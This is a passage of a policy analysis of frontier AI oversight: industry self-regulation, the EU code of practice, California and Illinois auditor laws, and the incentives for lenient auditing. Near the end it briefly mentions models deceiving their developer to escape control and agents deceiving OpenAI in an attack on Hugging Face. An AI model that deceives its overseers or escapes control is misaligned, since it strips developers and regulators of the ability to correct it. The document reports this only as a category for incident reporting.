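Developers also compete with the companies that would have to follow the rules. Suppose the review costs each developer $5 million in staff time and computing. That would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $50 million. Ferguson, the FTC chairman, has warned about rules that shield established companies from competition, and he will help write the task force's report.

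Hassabis's exemption for weaker models would spare most startups. But the body would set the thresholds, so established developers with influence over it could lower them just enough to cover a close rival. They could also choose tests that suit their own way of building models. The open-source representative Hassabis proposed for the board might object but could not stop this alone.

Government supervision can protect an industry from antitrust suits by its customers. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged investors fixed commissions for most of its history, until the SEC ended the practice in May 1975. The next month, the Supreme Court ruled that investors could not challenge the old rates under antitrust law, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. An AI industry body would also need some antitrust protection before competitors could safely agree to delay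 dangerous models. Congress could limit that protection to safety tests and leave prices and ordinary product decisions open to antitrust suits.

### Splitting the work

Nguyen and colleagues would divide the new regulator's work among separate organizations.

| Task | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Define what "safe" and "tested" mean | A standards process independent of the companies | Only sources outside the AI industry |
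| Build the shared tools for testing | An engineering group such as MLCommons, which creates common AI benchmarks | AI developers |
| Test the models | Public-interest institutions, perhaps a security research group like RAND working with a civil-rights nonprofit | Partly developers, through multiyear commitments tied to access |

The separation would let companies contribute engineers and computing power without setting the passing score. It would also let different evaluators use the same equipment, so a company could not dismiss a bad result by blaming an unusual test.

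Nobody has agreed to provide the neutral funding the plan needs. Congress could supply it but later cut it, and foundations could help, though some of their donors may own shares in AI companies. Splitting the work could also let each organization blame the others if a dangerous model passed, unless one of them were clearly responsible for the final decision.

### Who has no seat

Only developers and government officials took part in the December meeting about the Accord. The hospitals and banks that use AI bear much of the risk when a model fails, and they often know more than the model's developer about how it behaves in daily work. Companies that deploy AI formed their own council in November, but it gives them no vote on the Accord's standards. The Treasury's plan would have included Wall Street, which has far more political influence than hospital patients or small businesses.

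Nguyen and colleagues want to reserve places for allied governments and public-interest groups, and to protect funding for studies of privacy and other rights. In an interview on Lawfare, Nguyen said that evaluation needed more input from outside the leading developers and governments. The advocates in the facial recognition talks also had a seat, but they walked out because they could not change the result. A seat on an AI body would be more useful if members could see the test results and demand a public answer from the supervising agency.

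The Accord is very different from FINRA when both are judged by the conditions from the earlier cybersecurity and privacy cases. The ratings for the industry body Hassabis proposed are based on his published plan, but Congress or the White House could design it differently.

| Condition | The Accord | Hassabis's body | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal backstop | Partly, if the FTC can prove that a company deceived customers | No at first, then a ban on models that fail | Yes |
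| Funding independent of the companies checked | No | No, mostly industry money | Partly, since firms pay but cannot choose another regulator |
| Power to demand information | No | No at first, then access to models before release | Yes |
| Public-interest seats | No | Partly, through independent experts and open-source representatives | Partly, through a majority of public governors |
| Published results | No duty to publish | Not settled | Partly, since FINRA publishes most discipline but not its examination reports |
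| Survived a change of government | Not tested | Not tested | Yes |

FINRA does best on the conditions that come from law, and its critics mostly complain about how it uses its powers. Hassabis's body would have few such powers until its tests became compulsory. Fixing a date for that change, and letting the supervising agency decide whether to postpone it, would answer much of Bengio's objection. Congress would have to set the date, because companies that joined voluntarily could otherwise leave before it arrived.

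## Rules with legal force behind them: the EU code and state-recognized auditors

Under the White House Accord, a company that ignores its auditor breaks no law. The European Union, California and Illinois also want private experts to help write or check the rules for frontier AI, but they have backed that work with some public law.

### Who wrote the European code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as a chemical attack or a loss of control over a model. A code of practice explains how they can do this. Under the GDPR, a trade association drafts the privacy code for its own sector, but for AI the European Commission appointed outsiders to lead the drafting. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio was one of those who led work on the safety chapter. In a statement posted by the Future of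 Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, they describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the code's drafting process (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Developers, academics and civil-society groups commented on three drafts, and the chairs decided what to change. Companies therefore had less formal power than they have over the electric grid's standards, which normally must pass an industry ballot. The Commission published the final code on July 10, 2025, about two months later than planned, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

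In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had privileged access. The chairs met developers in separate workshops, while most other participants had to compete for attention in large online meetings. The Commission replied that developers were the main addressees of the code, and it promised to share records of the workshops with everyone else. Developers know best whether a proposed test is practical, but a consumer group that reads the record afterward can't answer a developer's argument during the workshop.

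It is harder to say whether this access changed the text. The third draft shortened the list of risks that every company had to assess and left others, such as large-scale discrimination, mostly to the company's judgment. Civil-society groups objected. The change doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the chairs may have had good scientific reasons to focus on a few catastrophic risks. The complaint still points to an avoidable weakness, since the Commission could have let a few public-interest experts attend the workshops.

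### What a company gains by signing

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, but the safety chapter applies only to the few that make the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that may help people carry out cyberattacks. The company must already have a written safety framework that defines how much risk it will accept. It tests the model, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and protects the model's weights against theft. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless the company can show that the model is similar to one already found safe, or has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company then sends the EU's AI Office a report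 explaining why it thinks the release is safe. If the model later contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the company has two days to make a first report.

The exception for when companies can't find qualified evaluators is understandable in such a new field, but it could become a loophole if companies set the bar for "qualified" very high. The AI Office can at least see when a company uses the exception.

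Signing is voluntary, and the code creates no new legal duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company may sign at any time, but until it does, it must demonstrate compliance in other ways. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than non-signatories. It can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

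Most of the leading Western developers signed the code in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, so it has to persuade the Commission in some other way that it manages the same risks. Most companies that rejected a code in the American facial recognition talks had no such law to comply with.

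The Act's duties for these models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

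For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. If compliance cost $50 million, it would be cheaper than violating the rules as long as the Commission had a just over 3 percent chance of discovering the violation and imposing the maximum. Real fines are usually well below the maximum, and discovering a violation takes skilled staff. But the law does allow a fine large enough to matter to the biggest developers.

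### Governments as licensers of private regulators

Many parties contributed to the European code, but a single public body enforces it. *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes using several private regulators. A government would decide what results it wanted and license the regulators to achieve them. Every company covered by the law would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which.

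For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum rate of serious crashes. One private regulator might inspect the software, while another might require cameras and study every near miss. If the cars of the second regulator's clients kept exceeding that rate, the government could revoke the regulator's license. The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would need to judge only the results. The proposal is meant to use the industry's speed and expertise without letting the industry set the goals.

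*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system. Developers that opted in would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and a private body authorized and overseen by government would check their compliance. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If a criminal used a certified model to write malware that shut down a hospital, the hospital could still sue the criminal but generally not the developer.

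Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly to AI, and he considers it essential that several private bodies try different approaches. He also wants them to oversee whole companies instead of single models, because developers update their models almost weekly and a threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will later cover models much weaker than the leading ones. Company-level oversight would also cover security, research practices and models used only internally. A private body could also pass safety information between rivals, who might risk an antitrust suit if they shared it directly.

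This bargain takes possible legal claims away from people who never agreed to it. The hospital would lose a possible claim against a company that could pay damages, in exchange for a lower chance of being attacked. That could be a good trade if certification makes models much safer, but a lenient certifier could make it a bad one. The offer might also attract few developers, since the protection is worth little if courts rarely hold developers responsible for what their customers do.

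### How California's bill lost its shield

California considered a version of Ball's bargain in Senate Bill 813. Its sponsor was Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The bill originally dealt with how long occupational therapists must keep their records. In March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for private AI certifiers, which he revised over the next 17 months.

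| Version | Who recognizes the private body | What an approved check does for a developer in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | A complete defense against claims for injury or property damage |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which the victim can try to disprove |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special protection |
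| September 2026, as enacted | Government Operations Agency | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the March version of the bill as civil immunity for developers. That version went further than Ball's plan, which protects developers only against claims over customers' misuse. By May, a victim could argue that a certified developer had been careless, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By January, the bill had dropped this weaker protection for developers too.

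The final law also replaced a proposed state commission with an existing agency that has less ambitious duties. Under the June 2026 version of the bill, the commission would have published two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a higher one for systems that substantially exceeded legal requirements, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The enacted law gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for recognizing "independent verification organizations". The agency must convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety.

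California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Senator Jerry McNerney's office presents the law as a way to establish independent evaluations of AI in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. But developers don't have to use the organizations the state recognizes, and those that do get very little in return. Removing the liability shield from the bill protected victims, but it also took away developers' main reason to volunteer. Recognition could still become valuable if insurers or large customers start to ask for it, as some already do with NIST's cybersecurity framework.

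### Registering the auditors

Newsom also signed Assembly Bill 1405, a companion law that regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, only auditors registered with the state may offer or conduct a covered AI audit, meaning an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor supplies information about its methods and qualifications, but registration doesn't prove competence, and the state must declare publicly that it does not endorse anyone on the list.

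The law's rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed than its entry requirements. An auditor may not evaluate a system or process that it helped design. The Accord's timetable seems to make this conflict likely. An auditor also can't staff an audit with anyone who worked on the same subject for the company in the previous 12 months, or let staff negotiate for a job with the company during the audit.

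Earlier versions also barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, the lead auditor could start there the day after signing the report, provided the two sides discussed the job only after the audit ended. That condition is hard to enforce and easy to get around, because an auditor can try to please a future employer without either of them mentioning a job.

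Registered accounting firms can follow their profession's own independence rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This spares experienced firms from duplicate rules. It also gives the largest auditors a separate supervisor, which may know a lot about financial records but very little about AI.

The agency can investigate reports of misconduct and remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year, based on the agency's own estimate. Auditors' fees are supposed to cover this cost. If 100 auditors registered and the estimate still held, each would owe $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which could keep small research groups out of the market.

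### From trusting developers to auditing them

Both California laws build on Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, summarize their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require an outside audit.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, describes California's law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check the claims. A year after the law passed, some basic choices still needed attention, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. The study concludes that California has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government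 receives enough information about serious incidents.

The Carnegie study nevertheless calls SB 53 a critical first step, and the law has already influenced New York and Illinois. The study's contributors know the subject well, but some now work for organizations involved in it. The study discloses that one has since joined Anthropic and another now works at California's emergency office, which receives the incident reports under SB 53. Ball, who advised the group, has since moved to OpenAI.

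On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recognizes the auditor | A state agency, under criteria it has yet to write | The same agency keeps a registry | Nobody; the developer chooses an auditor that meets the law's conditions |
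| Must a developer hire one? | No | No, but any auditor it hires for a covered audit must register | Yes, every year |
| Who pays | The company under review, at market rates | The company under review | The developer |
| Access | Left to the contract | Left to the contract, but the report must list gaps in access | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules |
| Barred conflicts | Pay tied to results; dependence on the company | Reviewing one's own work; certain recent or prospective jobs; interests that impair independence | A financial interest on either side; pay tied to results |
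| What the public sees | The state's criteria | Facts about the auditor, but no duty to publish the audit | A summary and a redacted report |
| Main date | Criteria by January 1, 2028 | Registration required from January 1, 2029 | Audits from January 1, 2028 |

### One company's Illinois audit

Suppose Larkspur, an invented developer, earns $800 million a year and trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, the threshold in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Because Larkspur's revenue exceeds $500 million, it counts as a large frontier developer. From January 2027 it must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. A year later, it must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

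Larkspur's framework promises that its security team will test each new model for hacking ability before employees use it widely. The auditor asks for the test records and the logs of internal use. Larkspur may make her read them in its office, without taking notes or making copies, but it must let her see what she reasonably needs. She finds that 2,000 employees were using the newest model three weeks before the test.

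Her report must describe this deviation, explain the reason for it and assess the company's internal controls. She can recommend that Larkspur block access to new models until the security team approves them, but she can't order it to. After receiving the signed report, Larkspur has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove details that would expose trade secrets or help an attacker, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and why.

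The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and the law allows Larkspur's redactions even if they ask for access to the report. This is a serious weakness because the officials who have to decide whether a redaction hides a violation may not be able to read the redacted text. Larkspur has to keep the full version, so the attorney general could probably seek it in a lawsuit, but she would need enough evidence to start one.

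The attorney general could sue Larkspur for failing to follow its own framework. The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation, or about 0.1 percent of Larkspur's annual revenue, and $3 million for a later one. If the safeguards cost $50 million, the fine alone would not give Larkspur enough reason to fund them, even if it were certain to be caught. Most of the incentive would have to come from the risk of bad publicity or of losing a large customer.

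Larkspur could also have avoided the violation by promising less. If its framework had said that the team would test new models "within a reasonable time", the auditor might have found nothing wrong. The law requires a developer to describe how it sets danger thresholds and reduces risks, but it doesn't set the thresholds. An honest auditor can therefore approve a company that follows a weak plan, much as PwC did at Facebook.

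The yearly audit also doesn't directly cover the law's duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. That duty is narrow because most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or very large losses. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might not have qualified unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

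### Would auditors compete to be lenient?

All these American arrangements let the developer choose its auditor. None lets the developer tie the auditor's pay to a favorable result, but the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. TRUSTe's record and the Gujarat trial both suggest that this freedom makes auditors more lenient. The small number of frontier developers could make the problem worse.

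Consider an auditor that earns $2 million in profit from each of five developers. One of them threatens to leave unless the auditor overlooks a violation. If the auditor refuses, it keeps $8 million. If it agrees, it keeps $10 million unless the state finds out and shuts it down, which happens with probability q. Leniency therefore pays when:

(1 − q) × 10 > 8

This is true whenever the chance of getting caught is below 20 percent. An auditor with 50 clients would refuse if the chance of losing its business were only 2 percent, because it has much more to lose. An auditor with a single client would earn nothing by refusing, so the threat of closure couldn't deter it. Honest professionals don't decide only by profit, but auditors who do would tend to win clients from them.

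Competition among auditors also has benefits. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a frontier model, and a single official method could be wrong for years before anyone noticed. A developer that wants to reassure hospitals or insurers might pay more for a strict auditor whose approval they trust. The case for competition is therefore strongest when buyers of AI can tell strict auditors from lenient ones. Ball's plan includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and government could withhold authorization from weak certifiers.

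Publishing the reports helps them do that, which makes Illinois stronger than California on this point. If one auditor reported no deviations at six companies while another found problems at five, outsiders would at least know which auditors to examine. But heavy redaction could make the reports impossible to compare, and a clean record might just mean that an auditor's clients were careful.

The state could provide a stronger safeguard by taking the choice away from developers, either assigning auditors itself or fixing each contract for several years. California and Illinois do neither. They also don't require a second auditor to repeat part of the work, although California's agency could investigate if an employee or outsider reported misconduct. Repeat checks would be expensive in a field with few experts, but a state could start by having one or two randomly chosen tests repeated each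 year. It could also cancel all of an auditor's approvals when it removed the auditor, so that developers who chose a lenient one would risk losing their approval.

Hadfield and Clark propose judging private regulators by results, which works better for frequent harms like car crashes than for rare catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have twice that. After ten years, there is about a 98 percent chance that the lenient regulator's clients have caused no disasters. A government that waited for results would learn too late which license to revoke. It could learn much sooner by giving every private regulator the same test model with known dangerous flaws and checking which regulators found them.
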